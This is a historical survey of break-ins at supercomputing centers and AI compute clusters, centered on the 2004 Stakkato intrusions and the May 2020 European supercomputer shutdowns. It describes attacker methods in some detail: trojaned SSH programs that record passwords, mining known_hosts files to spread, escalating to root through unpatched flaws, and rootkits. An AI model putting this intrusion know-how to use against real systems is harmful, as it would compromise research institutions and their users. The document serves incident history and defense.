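# Documented intrusions into supercomputing centers and AI compute clusters

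## What is a compute cluster, and why do intruders want one?

A compute cluster is a set of computers, joined by a fast network, that people use as one machine. A supercomputer is a very large cluster. Scientists use clusters to run climate models and particle physics calculations, and companies and universities have built many newer ones around graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Most clusters have many users at once, often hundreds or thousands, and a good share of them work for other institutions.

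Intruders have been breaking into compute clusters for more than two decades. The documented cases run from the Stakkato intrusions of 2004, in which attackers used stolen logins to enter one research site after another, to a break-in at Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in November 2026. Intruders have also broken into AI clusters on rented machines and used other people's cloud accounts to start GPUs at the owners' expense. Most of these cases are easy to follow once one knows how people normally run work on a cluster.

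### A working day

A physicist with an account on Perlmutter, the main system at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing center in California, might log in from a laptop with SSH (Secure Shell), the standard encrypted way to log in to a remote computer. According to NERSC's beginner's guide, *Welcome Home*, the login takes a password plus a six-digit code from an app that changes every thirty seconds. An intruder who controls the laptop can record the password as the physicist types it. The code makes that password much less useful, but *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) reports that most SSH servers still require only a password.

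The connection ends at a login node, the machine where users sign in, edit files and submit work. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides a cluster into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. Only the access zone, which contains the login nodes, connects directly to outside networks. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) adds that SSH on those nodes is usually the only entry point at national laboratories. An intruder with a stolen account therefore typically starts on a login node, which other users share. Guo and colleagues warn that one user can often see the commands and jobs of others, so the intruder can learn who is active and what they are running before breaking into anything else.

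After login the physicist lands in a home directory, a small private area (40 GB on Perlmutter) for scripts, notes and settings. These files are on shared storage. According to the training guide of RCAC, Purdue University's computing center, a file saved on the login node is also available on every compute node, because all the nodes mount the same file system. An intruder can therefore reach a key left in the home directory, or a program they planted there, from anywhere in the cluster. The bulky research data is in other storage areas that the same account can open.

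To use Perlmutter's computing power, the physicist submits a job to Slurm, the scheduler that queues users' programs and assigns them to compute nodes, the machines that do the calculations. NERSC gives the example of a user who asks for 100 nodes for four hours. Perlmutter has 4,864 compute nodes, 1,792 of them with GPUs, and a job in the regular queue can run for 48 hours. Anyone with the physicist's login can also submit jobs, which use up the hours allotted to the physicist's project. Compute nodes normally accept no connections from outside. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), for instance, lets users log in to a compute node only from the login node, and only while one of their jobs is running on it, according to NSC's *Using the login node(s)*.

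In the afternoon the physicist wants to continue on ARCHER2, the British national supercomputer, and types a second SSH command from Perlmutter's login node. This is normal. *Towards Experiment Execution in Support of Community Benchmark Workflows for HPC* (2025) calls SSH the de facto way to access Energy Department, National Science Foundation and university machines, and its plan for comparing them depends on SSH access. But the login node in California is now handling credentials for a center in Edinburgh, and an intruder with full control of that node can steal them. ARCHER2 now requires both a passphrase-protected key and a time-based code, so a stolen key alone is no longer enough to log in.

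### Passwords, keys and known hosts

SSH encrypts a password before sending it across the network, so an eavesdropper can't read it. But the SSH program the user runs and the server program that receives the login both have access to the unencrypted password. An intruder who replaces either program with a modified copy can record every password used to log in through it.

Keys avoid this weakness but have a different one. The user generates a pair of files. The public half goes into a list of authorized keys in the user's account on the server, and the user keeps the private half. At each login, the user's computer uses the private half to produce a signature that the server can check against the public half, without sending the private key itself. But according to NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (2015), any person or process that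 has the private key file can log in to the account. The server does not test identity any further unless the site adds another check.

A passphrase encrypts the key file, so a thief has to guess the passphrase before using the key. Queen Mary University of London also tells its users, in its *SSH tutorial*, to keep private keys on their own workstations and off the servers. Both practices are inconvenient for people who move between centers. Scripts that copy data overnight have nobody to type a passphrase, so keys for automated access are usually stored unencrypted on disk, according to NIST.

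An intruder can also use the list of authorized keys to keep access to an account. Adding one line to the list lets the intruder log in even after the password is changed. Sites often do not audit these lists, so an extra key can go unnoticed for years.

The first time a user connects to a server, the SSH program stores the server's name and public key in a file called known_hosts, so that it can warn the user if an impostor answers next time. Unless the names are scrambled, an intruder can use the file to see where the user has accounts, and therefore where the user's stolen password or key will probably work.

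Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006), in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, measured how much an intruder could learn this way. Volunteers and system administrators ran a collection script on 173 machines, which held 2,477 accounts with known_hosts files. Those files listed 12,035 different addresses. Four of the machines had more than a hundred users each and listed more than a thousand destinations. The researchers inferred that these were gateways, which people log in to on the way to other machines. A cluster's login node is often used as a gateway. The script also found 447 private keys, 276 of which (61.7%) had no passphrase.

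An attacker who started from a typical machine in the sample and followed the lists from host to host could reach thousands of machines in three steps. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes the attacker can break into every machine on the way. The sample was also neither random nor recent. The lists help an attacker spread even if the true number is lower. In the 2004 attacks, logs at one site showed the intruder reading a known_hosts file and immediately connecting to the machines in it.

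OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, gained an option in March 2005 to store the names in scrambled form. A message on its developers' mailing list that May, *known_hosts vulnerability?*, pointed out that a user's command history reveals the same destinations, and that an intruder already inside an account can plant a fake SSH program and wait for the user to run it.

### From one account to the whole machine

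An ordinary account lets a user read their own files and run their own jobs. Root access is full administrative control of a machine, which lets an intruder read, change or destroy every user's data, replace system programs and install hidden ways back in. Using a software flaw to get from an ordinary account to root access is called privilege escalation.

Gaining root is worth more on a cluster than on an office computer. Guo and colleagues warn that root on one compute node may amount to root on all of them, depending on how the site is configured. The nodes share storage, and most cluster file systems rely on each node's operating system to enforce who may read which files. An intruder who controls that operating system can pose as any user and open that user's home directory, including the private keys inside.

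Intruders who get this far often install a rootkit, software that hides their files, processes and logins from the administrators. Because the machine's own commands may then give false output, a normal-looking list of running programs is little evidence that the machine is safe. Administrators have to check it from outside or rebuild it from clean copies.

### What intruders have wanted

The obvious reason to break into a compute cluster is to use its computing time. Intruders usually make money from it through cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. This is profitable because the victim pays for the hardware and electricity.

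Other intruders have sought stored data. Clusters hold unpublished research, personal information, commercial secrets and, increasingly, AI models. NIST's newest guidance on cluster security (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) lists AI models among the things to protect.

For an intruder who wants to reach a whole research community, the logins on a login node with a thousand users from a hundred institutions are more useful than the processors behind it. A compromised cluster is also a good base for attacking other targets, because it has a fast connection and an address that administrators at other research sites are used to seeing in their logs.

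These aims leave very different traces. A miner runs processors at full capacity, and someone eventually notices the load or the bill. Someone stealing credentials needs almost no computing power and tries to stay hidden, so the absence of strange jobs doesn't show that a center has no intruder.

Peisert (2016), in *Cybersecurity for HPC Systems*, a talk from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also lists disruption and the alteration of code or data as threats. Much of the recorded disruption came from defenders taking their own machines offline to clean them. Alteration is harder to rule out. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, include the loss of trust in stored data and finished computations among the consequences of a breach. A center can lose that trust even if the intruder altered no results.

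### Why the machines are hard to guard

A research cluster exists to run code that its operators have never seen, whereas a company can decide which programs its staff may run and treat anything else as suspect. Prout and colleagues, who run the supercomputing center at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, write that "every HPC [high-performance computing] user is a software developer," and add that software is not most users' main field of expertise. Much of the code is a first draft with no security built in. At universities, new students arrive every autumn and begin learning from scratch.

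The users also work for different employers with different rules. A center can set conditions for its own login nodes, but it has little control over a user's laptop in another country that holds the private key, or over the security of other clusters where the same person has accounts. Cutting the machine off from the internet would defeat its purpose. According to workshop slides published by NIST, many US science systems are "extremely open", serve international collaborations, and cannot use firewalls in the usual way.

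Speed is the other constraint. Prout and colleagues cite figures showing that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws disclosed in 2018, reduce performance by 15% to 40%. On a machine the size of Perlmutter, that would be like switching off roughly 730 to 1,950 compute nodes. Many other patches don't slow the machine but require a restart, which means waiting for jobs that run for two days to finish. Delaying a patch gives intruders more time to use a known flaw to gain root access.

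A cluster's size also rules out some standard security tools. Storage can easily hold a petabyte (a million gigabytes) or more, and user data often has no backup. Guo and colleagues say that existing malware scanners, designed for single machines, are too slow for that much data and can slow down running jobs. They also consider it unreasonable to put forensic software on every node.

Still, Prout and colleagues argue that many security measures do not slow a cluster at all. Their center had been hiding each user's processes from other users for years when a flaw in Slurm became public in 2020, and that setting had already protected the center from it. Sometimes security conflicts with convenience rather than performance. Users like to work in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents in a web browser that can run code, and the easy way to offer them is a central service on the login node. The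 San Diego Supercomputer Center forbids this because the service would run as root on a machine with thousands of user accounts, according to *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025).

### Rented clusters and cloud accounts

An academic supercomputer has a permanent staff, users who applied for their accounts, and a login node that is meant to face the internet. A company or research group that needs GPUs for a few months is more likely to rent machines and run a cluster on them itself. A rented cluster can look much the same from the inside. In *Can I run workloads directly on the login node*, the GPU rental firm CoreWeave tells customers to keep heavy work off the login node and submit it through Slurm, as universities have told students for decades.

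But many AI teams use other software, such as Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python and AI work over a cluster. Its makers designed it for use inside a trusted network. If a team leaves Ray's control page open to the internet, an intruder may not need a password. The cloud provider won't necessarily step in. Under the usual division of duties, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the provider secures the building and the hardware, and the customer has to secure the operating system and everything that runs on it.

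When a cloud account can start GPU machines on demand, a cluster may not exist until an intruder creates one. The intruder steals the authority to start machines and bill them to the account holder. This authority often comes from an access key, a short string of characters that a programmer may have left in a configuration file or in published code. The intruder doesn't need to escalate privileges or move from host to host, and the victim may first discover the theft when the invoice arrives.

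### What counts, and on whose word

In this history, an intrusion is any use of a cluster, its accounts or its data without permission from the people responsible for it. Failed password guesses do not count, nor do flaws that researchers demonstrated only on their own test machines. Insiders are a borderline case because an employee who mines cryptocurrency on the office supercomputer has not broken in, but the theft and the difficulty of noticing it are much the same as with an outsider.

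The sources for these cases differ in what they can establish. The victim has the logs and knows the machine, so its own report is usually the best evidence of how the intruder got in and how long the repair took. But the victim also has a reputation to protect, and "we found no evidence of data theft" can mean that the logs were missing. Notices from a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) help other sites check their own systems. They tend to give precise indicators of compromise, meaning the file names, addresses and other traces an intruder leaves, but are vague about who was hit. Court records are better evidence of who did it, because a prosecutor had to prove a case, but they come years late and cover only the acts charged.

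Security vendors often see patterns that no single victim can, such as the same mining program on hundreds of exposed machines. But they also sell protection against these attacks, and they frequently estimate the number of machines hit or money lost from the outside, so their technical descriptions are usually more reliable than their totals. Attackers' own claims, typically advertisements for stolen data, are the least reliable. A sample of real files can show that the seller obtained some data, but not how much or from which machine.

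## How did the Stakkato intruder get into TeraGrid and so many other sites?

Around the end of 2003, staff at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) began hearing about a series of similar break-ins at other research sites. An intruder had gained root on shared machines and replaced the SSH program with a version that recorded usernames and passwords. When a user connected from one of those machines to another center, the intruder could log in there with the same password. The break-ins reached SDSC in late March 2004, according to Singer's *tempting fate* (2005), an article in the system administrators' magazine *;login:*.

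*Hackers Strike Advanced Computing Networks* (Krebs, 2004) reported that the known victims by mid-April included Stanford University, Argonne National Laboratory, the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Argonne, NCSA and SDSC all belonged to TeraGrid, a network of supercomputers that the US National Science Foundation funded for researchers across the country. The attacks continued for about another year. The intruder stole source code from the network equipment maker Cisco and sent taunting messages under the name Stakkato. Investigators traced the attacks to a 16-year-old in Uppsala, Sweden. A Swedish court convicted him for a small part of them, and it is still unclear whether he acted alone.

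*Supercomputing Hacks Tread Familiar Path* (Fisher, 2004) describes the intruder's methods as nearly identical to those West German hackers used to break into Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1986. But by 2004 thousands of scientists were logging in to each other's supercomputers every day, so the same methods could reach many more sites.

### From one stolen password to the next

The best description from the time is *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* (2004), a bulletin that Stanford's computing department, ITSS, published on April 10 while the attacks were still going on. Nixon's talk *Our Current Threat Environment* (2013) went through the same break-in routine from the intruder's side. The talk came from Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, which was itself a victim.

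The Stakkato intruder first logged in with an ordinary user's password, usually one they had recorded on another machine they already controlled. They captured some passwords from network traffic, because people still used programs such as telnet that send passwords unencrypted. Others came from copied password files. These files hold only scrambled passwords, but a cracking program can scramble one guess after another and look for a match, which works well on weak passwords.

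The intruder then logged in. The server treated this as a normal login by a known user, and often there were no failed attempts before it. Once inside, according to Nixon, the intruder turned off the record of typed commands and mapped the site to find out who the administrators were, where the site kept its shared software, and which machines used the same file servers. The user's known_hosts file listed further machines, and Schechter and colleagues later measured how far an attacker could spread using such lists. The intruder tried the stolen account on every machine found this way and noted each one's operating system version.

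The intruder did all this to find a machine that somebody had forgotten to update. Nixon remarked that a large site is bound to have one. On such a machine, the intruder used a known flaw in Linux or Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, to go from the user's account to root. Some of the flaws had been public for months. Someone had published a working attack for one of the Solaris flaws on April 8, only two days before Stanford's bulletin. If every machine was up to date, the intruder could still use the account to run a password cracker called John the Ripper and wait for a better login.

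At some sites, an intruder with root on one machine could quickly get root on any other machine that used the same storage. A file server normally refuses to treat another machine's root user as its own root, a precaution called root squashing, but these sites had turned it off for convenience. The intruder could therefore leave a program on the shared storage that gave root to whoever ran it, then run it on the other machines.

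Finally the intruder replaced the SSH software with a version that worked normally but sent users' usernames, passwords, private keys and key passphrases to a destination the intruder chose. On some Linux machines the intruder also installed SucKIT, a rootkit that recorded passwords and kept a hidden way back in. SucKIT hid any file whose name ended in certain letters, and the US Energy Department's incident response team used this to test for it. An administrator could create an empty file with such a name and list the directory. If the file was missing from the list, the machine had the rootkit.

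With the new passwords, the intruder started again at the next site.

### Why every login node counted for so much

The altered SSH program on a login node collected passwords from everyone who used it, whereas breaking into one scientist's laptop would have exposed only that scientist's accounts. *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (Markoff and Bergman, 2005) reported that at many sites a single computer supplied the SSH program to all the others, so one replacement could capture the passwords of tens or hundreds of users. If 200 people used that copy and one in ten connected from there to another center, the intruder would have twenty ways into other sites without having attacked any of them.

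Research computing suited this kind of attack well. SDSC had several thousand users, most of them at other institutions. TeraGrid had gone further than most in making its centers alike. Barlow and Sharma, two members of NCSA's security staff, pointed out in a 2007 talk, *Unique Challenges for Incident Response in a Grid Environment*, that TeraGrid sites shared the same users, similar hardware and a common set of software. A password or an attack that worked at one center was therefore worth trying at the next.

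Barlow and Sharma also blamed the fact that sites generally trusted their users and were slow to patch flaws that only a logged-in user could exploit. Giving those flaws low priority is sensible if only legitimate users can log in, but an intruder who has a user's password can exploit them too.

The intruder seems to have done most of this by hand. Barlow and Sharma described someone very persistent with few automated tools, while the experts Markoff and Bergman interviewed admired a clever system for automating password theft. Both accounts can be right, because the altered programs collected passwords automatically while a person worked through the results.

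### How Stanford noticed

Many systems show users the time of their last login, and a user at Stanford saw a login from a time when she had not been there. Other users complained that a machine had become very slow, usually because John the Ripper was running on it. Some machines produced strange errors when they restarted because the rootkit did not match their version of the operating system.

Administrators also found clues in the logs. In one extract that Stanford published, a remote machine tried two accounts that the university had already disabled and then got in with a third, all within twenty seconds. A legitimate user doesn't usually try three different people's accounts. Another sign was root switching into an ordinary user's account. Administrators have little reason to do this, since root can already do everything the user can, but an intruder may want to impersonate that user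 on another machine.

Krebs reported that Stanford's technicians quarantined at least 30 computers. The bulletin advised owners to rebuild compromised machines completely and not to trust a clean result from a rootkit scanner. After it came out, administrators at other institutions contacted Stanford's security officer, Tina Bird, to report similar intrusions. Without the bulletin, several of them might have kept treating theirs as a local problem.

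### Six mistakes in San Diego

In December 2003 Abe Singer, a security researcher at SDSC, published an article on how the center kept intruders out without firewalls. He identified six mistakes in his slightly rueful account of the intrusion the following spring, which is the fullest account any of the victims has published.

The first warning was an automatic email reporting that someone using an administrator's account had tried and failed to run a command as root. A phone call established that it was not the administrator. The intruder had made the attempt on the machine SDSC used to manage its other computers, where root could issue commands to all of them. It failed because the intruder lacked the separate credentials SDSC required for administrative commands.

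Singer and colleagues followed the logs back to a workstation, where a process called "foosh" was running as root. It disappeared within minutes, probably because the intruder had noticed them looking. The logs also showed how the intruder had arrived. A user had logged in from a collaborating research site. Less than a minute later, the same user logged in again from a home cable connection in the Pacific Northwest, then logged in to every other SDSC machine where that user had an account. Singer phoned the collaborating site to say it probably had an intruder, and its staff confirmed this within a couple of hours.

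SDSC's first mistake was not restarting the workstation after installing the right patch, which left the old, vulnerable system running. The staff rebuilt it and restarted the other machines that had the same patch waiting. A couple of days later the intruder gained root on another machine through a different flaw, whose patch was also waiting for a restart. SDSC's second mistake was to decide that the trouble lay with Solaris 8 and deal only with the machines running it. That weekend the intruder took over a machine running Solaris 9. The staff then restarted machines one at a time until midnight, but made a third mistake by leaving a few specialized ones for their own administrators to restart. By morning the intruder had taken over one of those and used it to send a boastful message, with rude pictures made of text characters, to every address they could find at SDSC and the neighboring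 university.

When the press called, a spokesman said that the attacker had reached only a few systems at the edge and not the center's infrastructure (mistake four). This was true when he said it. The day after the article appeared, the intruder gained root on the login node of one of SDSC's supercomputers, sent all its users a message quoting the article, and shut the machine down. The intruder probably got in through an unpatched file transfer server that should not have been running there (mistake five). The supercomputer was due to be retired within weeks, so SDSC left it off.

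Meanwhile, another university had found John the Ripper running on its cluster, trying to crack what looked like part of SDSC's password file, which included Singer's scrambled password. SDSC changed the passwords of all of its several thousand users, and intruder activity decreased.

Then another university called to say it had found a copy of Singer's email inbox, with messages from a couple of weeks after the cleanup. There was no sign that anyone had root, and no suspicious login to Singer's account. It took a few weeks to find the explanation. One of the file servers accepted requests from ordinary programs, not just from the operating systems of the machines connected to it, and did not verify the user identity those programs gave. An intruder with any account could use a well-known old tool to read and change the files of any user except root. That was enough to copy an inbox or add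 a key to a user's list of authorized keys. SDSC's previous server had not been vulnerable to this, and the staff had assumed that the new one wasn't either (mistake six). Before they could fix the problem, which required changing a single setting, the intruder erased a couple of home directories and SDSC took itself off the internet.

The early public statements now look optimistic. In mid-April, SDSC's spokeswoman told Krebs that intruders had gained access to its systems over four days and that staff had patched each one. Singer's chronology starts in late March and covers many weeks. *Hackers breach supercomputer centers* (Roberts, 2004) includes a more accurate assessment from Jonathan Bingham, who warned that rebuilding and patching machines did not guarantee that the intruder had gone. Bingham's company sold software for detecting hidden intruders, so he had a commercial interest in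 saying this, but the copied inbox supported his warning.

### Was TeraGrid itself breached?

Some researchers could not use TeraGrid for up to five days in April while investigators assessed the damage, Argonne's Pete Beckman told Krebs. The National Center for Atmospheric Research shut off access to its supercomputers and expected to stay closed until the following week. Beckman compared the shutdown to an airport closing a terminal over a small security lapse, and thought the attackers had done little more than see how much access they could get. Other experts worried that someone with that much computing power could knock large parts of the internet offline, but this did not happen.

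Accounts differ on what the intruder reached. Sangtae Kim of the National Science Foundation told Roberts that the attackers had broken into systems at TeraGrid's partner centers, but not into any that were part of TeraGrid itself. Krebs reported the same week that hackers had broken into TeraGrid systems at NCSA and SDSC. Three years later, Barlow and Sharma described "a large scale attack across the TeraGrid" that targeted login nodes to replace their SSH programs. Kim may have been distinguishing the shared network from the machines at each center, or may have spoken too early. In either case, Barlow and Sharma's NCSA account is preferable because they had better access to the evidence than either reporter.

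### Watching the Cisco theft

In May 2004 a small team of security specialists from the supercomputing laboratories was still following the intruder from one compromised machine to another. On one machine they saw the altered SSH program capture a legitimate user's passwords to computers at Cisco, whose routers carry much of the internet's traffic.

The team warned Cisco, but Markoff and Bergman reported that the intruder took the company's software almost immediately, before Cisco could respond. An intruder can use a stolen password at once, and the people who saw the theft could not disable an account at another organization. US prosecutors later dated the break-in to May 12 and 13.

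The stolen code came from IOS, the operating system that runs Cisco's routers. InternetNews reported in *Cisco Investigating Stolen Source Code* that a Russian security website said the hackers had taken 800 megabytes of it. Part of the code appeared online. Cisco confirmed a breach but not the amount. It said it did not believe the intruder had reached customer information or financial systems. A year later, it said the code's publication had not increased the risk to customers. Markoff and Bergman found no evidence that anyone had used the code to attack routers. One security expert on the case guessed that the intruder took the code to show off in online chat rooms.

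That same month, investigators installed monitoring software on the University of Minnesota's network, which the intruder was using as a base. In two days they saw the intruder try to break into more than 100 locations and gain root access at more than 50. The team warned victims when it could, and those sites shut the intruder out and patched their systems, but they could not secure machines as fast as the intruder broke into new ones.

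### From Illinois to Uppsala

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) opened Major Case 216. According to *FBI Major Case 216*, a case study from NCSA (Ricker, Barlow and Adams, 2008), its agents at first took seriously the possibility that a foreign government was behind the attacks. At the peak, 50 federal agents were working on the case.

NCSA did much of the tracing. When an intruder reaches a machine through other compromised machines, the logs on the target show only the address of the last one. Investigators have to persuade that machine's owners to check their own logs for the address of the one before it. NCSA's team did this by hand, through several sites in the United States, then France and Croatia, and finally Sweden. James Barlow, NCSA's head of incident response, described the work at a conference session that Joe McLaughlin reported on for Fordham University. NCSA monitored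 the suspect's internet address while the FBI made arrangements with the Swedish authorities.

It also noticed screenshots the suspect had put on the internet of desktop patterns his girlfriend had made for him. Windows left open in the screenshots showed that he was logged in to a computer he had no permission to use.

Swedish police raided his home and seized his computers. Computerworld New Zealand put the raid in 2004, but early 2005 seems more likely. Expert witnesses said the intrusions stopped after the raid, and Ricker and colleagues date the last attacks to March 2005.

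In emails to a geophysics graduate student in Berkeley whose computer he had broken into, Stakkato claimed to have stolen blueprints of the F-18 fighter from a naval air station in Maryland. The Navy told Markoff and Bergman that any attempt there had been too minor to produce a report. The White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, which he also claimed to have breached, confirmed unauthorized access but said he had obtained only weather forecasts. A security expert on the case confirmed break-ins at several NASA sites. Stakkato also erased the student's files, and she lost a year and a half of email. She guessed that she had provoked him by calling him a "quaint hacker" in a message to her system administrators, which he was reading.

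### What the courts decided

In November 2006 a prosecutor in Uppsala charged the young man, by then 18, with breaking into systems at seven Swedish universities, according to The Local's *Swedish teen genius charged with hacking* (2006). The district court acquitted him. A year later the Svea Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal and convicted him of intrusions in 2004 at the universities of Linköping, Umeå and Uppsala, according to an Associated Press report in the NZ Herald. Computerworld New Zealand reported seven offenses, while Nixon reported six.

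He received a suspended sentence because he was 16 or younger at the time, and he had to pay damages. The Local's *FBI investigates Swedish hacker* (2007) gave the sum as 181,467 kronor, about $28,000, while Computerworld New Zealand reported more than 200,000. Part of the money went to the national supercomputer center in Linköping. People who worked on the investigation put the total cost of the attacks in the millions of dollars, nearly all of it for staff time spent investigating, warning other sites and cleaning up.

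Barlow said that the screen images had led directly to the conviction, but the defense lawyer said that the prosecution had shown no link between his client's computer and the ones attacked. The young man admitted writing some of the tools, but argued that other people had access to them and to his server, and were probably responsible. This is possible, as the FBI was looking for accomplices in Britain and elsewhere in 2005. He said that he would appeal to the Supreme Court. Ricker and colleagues still described him as convicted in February 2008, so an appeal had evidently not cleared him by then.

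None of this covered the United States. On May 5, 2009, a federal grand jury in California indicted Philip Gabriel Pettersson, "aka Stakkato," then 21, on five counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*. One count was for the intrusion at Cisco and two were for taking Cisco's trade secrets. The other two concerned computers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, including its supercomputing division, in May and October 2004. Each count carried up to ten years in prison.

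Pettersson had denied the American break-ins, and the indictment did not prove he was responsible. Officials also linked him to attacks on NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, White Sands, MIT, Stanford and the physics laboratory CERN, according to *Swede Charged in Alleged Attacks on NASA, Cisco* (2009), a news report reproduced by Packet Storm, but the indictment did not charge him with any of those attacks. Extradition was unlikely, and in February 2010 Sweden agreed to take over the prosecution, according to *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Neither country seems to have announced an outcome since.

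Only the intrusions at Swedish universities have been proven. The Cisco and NASA charges remain allegations. Neither country's charges included the break-ins at San Diego, Stanford and NCSA, and the case that the same person was behind them rests on the investigators' tracing.

### How many sites?

The published counts differ enormously because the people counting could see different amounts.

| What they counted | When | Who counted |
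|---|---|---|
| 8 machines with root compromises, out of several hundred at SDSC | Spring 2004 | SDSC's staff, in Singer |
| At least 30 computers in quarantine at Stanford | April 2004 | Stanford's technicians, in Krebs |
| As many as 20 institutions targeted | By mid-April 2004 | Two unnamed employees of affected sites, in Krebs |
| More than 50 locations with root compromises, out of more than 100 attempts | Two days in May 2004 | Investigators at Minnesota, in Markoff and Bergman |
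| More than 1,000 sites | August 2003 to March 2005 | Ricker and colleagues; Nixon gives the same figure |

SDSC's figure is the most reliable, though Singer added that it covered only what the staff could detect. The total of more than 1,000 is an investigators' figure that no court has tested, and its "sites" range from military bases and federal laboratories to private individuals' computers. The total is still plausible, because at the rate seen in Minnesota the intruder would have reached it in about forty days, and the attacks lasted more than a year and a half.

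### What the defenders learned

SDSC had been taking about a month to install patches. It shortened that time and decided that restarting a patched machine mattered more than keeping it running. It also began to require a code from a hardware token, as a second proof of identity, on its most critical machines, which only administrators used. Singer still thought tokens for all users would cost too much, mostly in support.

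Singer did not change his mind about firewalls. SDSC would have had to let SSH through for its own users, and the intruder also came in by SSH, often from the same outside machines as those users. Other precautions had helped. The center kept copies of its logs on a separate server, where an intruder who erased the originals could not reach them. It could reinstall a Solaris machine in about two hours and a Linux machine in half an hour, mostly unattended, so staff did not have to hesitate before wiping one. Another site had to rebuild all its compromised machines by hand. At a third, administrators logged in directly as root over SSH from workstations the intruder controlled, which allowed the intruder to collect the root password.

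Singer's closing advice included "Don't taunt the animals" and "reboot everything." He also told readers to assume that the attacker is reading their messages. The student in Berkeley had discovered that the attacker was reading hers.

The difficulty for TeraGrid's centers was finding all of a user's accounts quickly after one was compromised, since the same scientist might have a different username at each site. The centers set up a page for looking up usernames, a list of emergency contacts, and weekly calls about incidents. They gave victims a questionnaire that asked where else they used the same password and which of their accounts the centers could close. NCSA's staff also described a database of every successful login, which could flag a user who connected from a new address. One report from it covered 389 users who had connected from 722 different addresses, so a new address alone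 can't have been strong evidence of a break-in.

Later intruders sometimes tried to trick staff instead of relying on software. Barlow and Sharma described another TeraGrid incident in which someone took over a network administrator's desktop computer and used it to reach a monitoring machine. The intruder then sent instant messages to colleagues in the administrator's name, claiming that there had been a breach and asking for the root password to a login node. One colleague offered to post the password on a blog, but nobody handed it over.

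Nearly ten years after the attacks, Nixon estimated that 90% of incidents in the European research computing community came from stolen or weak SSH credentials. Intruders who went on to gain root almost always used a known flaw with an available patch, or a stolen root password. Nixon concluded that sites would be much more secure if they dealt with those two weaknesses.

Nixon had a recent example from the University of Oslo, where in 2011 staff found an altered SSH server program on a login node of their cluster, Titan. Nixon helped reconstruct the break-in from the times when files had changed. At 22:08 on June 23, someone had touched a standard system program in a way consistent with a known attack on a flaw from the previous year. By 22:18 the altered SSH software was in place. The intruder compromised the second login node before one in the morning and the cluster's master machine three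 weeks later. The investigation was under way in August, so the intruder may have been recording passwords for more than six weeks. Investigators traced the break-in to the account of a user at a European astrophysics facility, where many machines also had altered SSH programs, and from there to three or four large astrophysics sites around the world before losing the trail.

A few months later another intruder was stealing passwords by replacing SSH programs in Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The victims included KPN, the largest Dutch telephone company. The police eventually caught the intruder, who was Dutch and 16 years old, like the suspect in Uppsala.

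## How did stolen logins shut supercomputers across Europe in May 2020?

On Monday, May 11, 2020, the University of Edinburgh team that ran ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, took it offline because of a "security exploitation", according to Duo's *Attacks knock supercomputing sites offline*. Operators in the German state of Baden-Württemberg shut down five systems the same day. By the weekend, users were also locked out of supercomputers in Jülich, Dresden, Garching (near Munich) and Switzerland.

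Intruders had been logging in with SSH credentials stolen from scientists, gaining root access and collecting more credentials for the next site, much as the Stakkato intruder had done sixteen years earlier. They mined cryptocurrency on some machines, and news reports soon described the intrusions that way, but investigators found no miner on most of the affected supercomputers. Nobody has publicly established what the intruders wanted from those systems.

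### Who closed, and for how long

bwHPC's *IT security incident*, a notice to users of Baden-Württemberg's research clusters, lists the five systems but gives no cause and no reopening date. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which ran two of them, said that the attackers had used stolen accounts and that a quick repair was unlikely, according to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked*. The operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, said that an intruder had used a stolen account to gain root and that the attack might have begun on January 9. That was four months before the closures.

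On Wednesday ARCHER's team told users to change their passwords and SSH keys, and described "a major issue across the academic community". By Friday the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) in Garching and the centers in Jülich and Dresden had taken machines offline. The Swiss national center, CSCS, announced its own break-in on Saturday, according to SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers*. The same day, the physicist Robert Helling published an analysis of malware from a physics cluster at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that Patrick Beuth, a journalist at Der Spiegel, had counted at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany, six of them offline.

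A few operators later gave more detail. In a June newsletter from LRZ (2020), the center's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, confirmed that someone had "penetrated our systems and manipulated them". HZDR, a research center in Dresden, announced the exact hours of its closure in *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys* (2020). The fullest account is Davenport's talk *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (2026), which goes through the break-in hour by hour. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath.

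| System | Closed to users | What the operator confirmed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | From May 11; its team hoped to reopen early the following week | A break-in, part of a wider series | Duo |
| bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II, Karlsruhe | May 11 to mid-June | Attacks using stolen accounts | KIT; DefenseMirror |
| JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk, Baden-Württemberg | From May 11, with no return date | A security incident | bwHPC |
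| Balena, Bath | May 13 to May 22 | Unauthorized access, probably through other centers | Davenport |
| JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS, Jülich; Taurus, Dresden | Offline by May 15 | No technical details | Duo; SecurityWeek |
| SuperMUC-NG, Garching | Mid-May until after June 4, though it kept running jobs | Intruders had manipulated its systems | LRZ |
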